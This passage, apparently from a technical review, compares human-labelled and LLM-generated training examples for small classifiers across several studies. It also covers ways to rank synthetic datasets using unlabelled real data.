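Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, compared human-labelled and synthetic examples in 11 languages. The tasks included identifying a text's topic, its sentiment or the intent behind a request. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the synthetic examples after seeing ten real ones. Small classifiers fine-tuned on up to about 100 examples did about equally well with either kind. Beyond that number, human-labelled examples kept improving the results, while synthetic ones helped less and less. With 400 examples, the gap was up to 10% in languages with little or moderate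 training data, and up to 5% in English and German. The researchers, who had not tried to diversify the synthetic text, attribute the gap to its lack of variety.

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, trained models on mixtures of human and synthetic examples. Half of their eight datasets concern fact verification, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, much as a hallucination detector does. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones usually did little harm, but replacing the last 10% caused performance to drop sharply. In training sets of 5,000 examples, replacing 125 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved the results.

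They also estimated how many synthetic examples would match the benefit of adding 200 human ones. For WANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the median estimate was about 16,900, or 85 for each human example. For FEVER, a fact-verification dataset, it was only 237, because performance had already levelled off. The estimates come from extending a fitted curve, so the larger ones mainly indicate that more synthetic data would not have closed the gap.

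The two studies are compatible. For a developer with no other data, the first 100 human examples may help no more than 100 synthetic ones. They help more once synthetic data have stopped improving the classifier, because they can contain cases that the synthetic data leave out. The bug detectors trained on injected bugs and then on real ones benefited in a similar way.

Synthetic data can still be the cheaper choice. In the preference study described earlier, a human label cost about 130 times as much as a synthetic example. At that ratio, even WANLI's 85 synthetic examples would cost less than one human example, if the fitted curve holds that far.

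### Choosing synthetic data without labels

Unlabelled real data can help developers choose between synthetic datasets before they pay for any labels. *SYNQUE* (Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested several ways of doing this. One trains a simple classifier to distinguish synthetic inputs from real ones, and gives a dataset a better score if its inputs are harder to tell from real ones. Another has a language model describe how the two sets differ, then uses a second model to rate how real each synthetic example looks.

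The researchers compared the average performance of models trained on each method's three top-ranked datasets with the average for all the datasets. The best method for each task raised the F1 score from 49.6 to 55.3 for judging the sentiment of financial tweets, and accuracy from 37.8% to 43.8% for turning questions into database queries. On web navigation, the best improvement was only from 25.8% to 26.5%, and on image classification, models trained on some methods' top three datasets did worse than average.

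On the database task, the average rank correlation between the first method's scores and actual performance rose from 0.16 with 25 real samples to 0.59 with 50. In a similar check by Odunlami and colleagues, a classifier separated real from synthetic images almost perfectly, which suggests that the synthetic images did not cover the real ones.

None of Chen and Zhong's tasks involved a quality classifier, for which unlabelled outputs are less informative. If 10% of a model's outputs are bad, a random sample of 50 contains about five bad ones. Comparing that sample with the synthetic set would mostly show whether the synthetic good examples look like real good outputs. To find out whether the synthetic bad examples look like real errors, developers would still have to label enough outputs to find some real errors.
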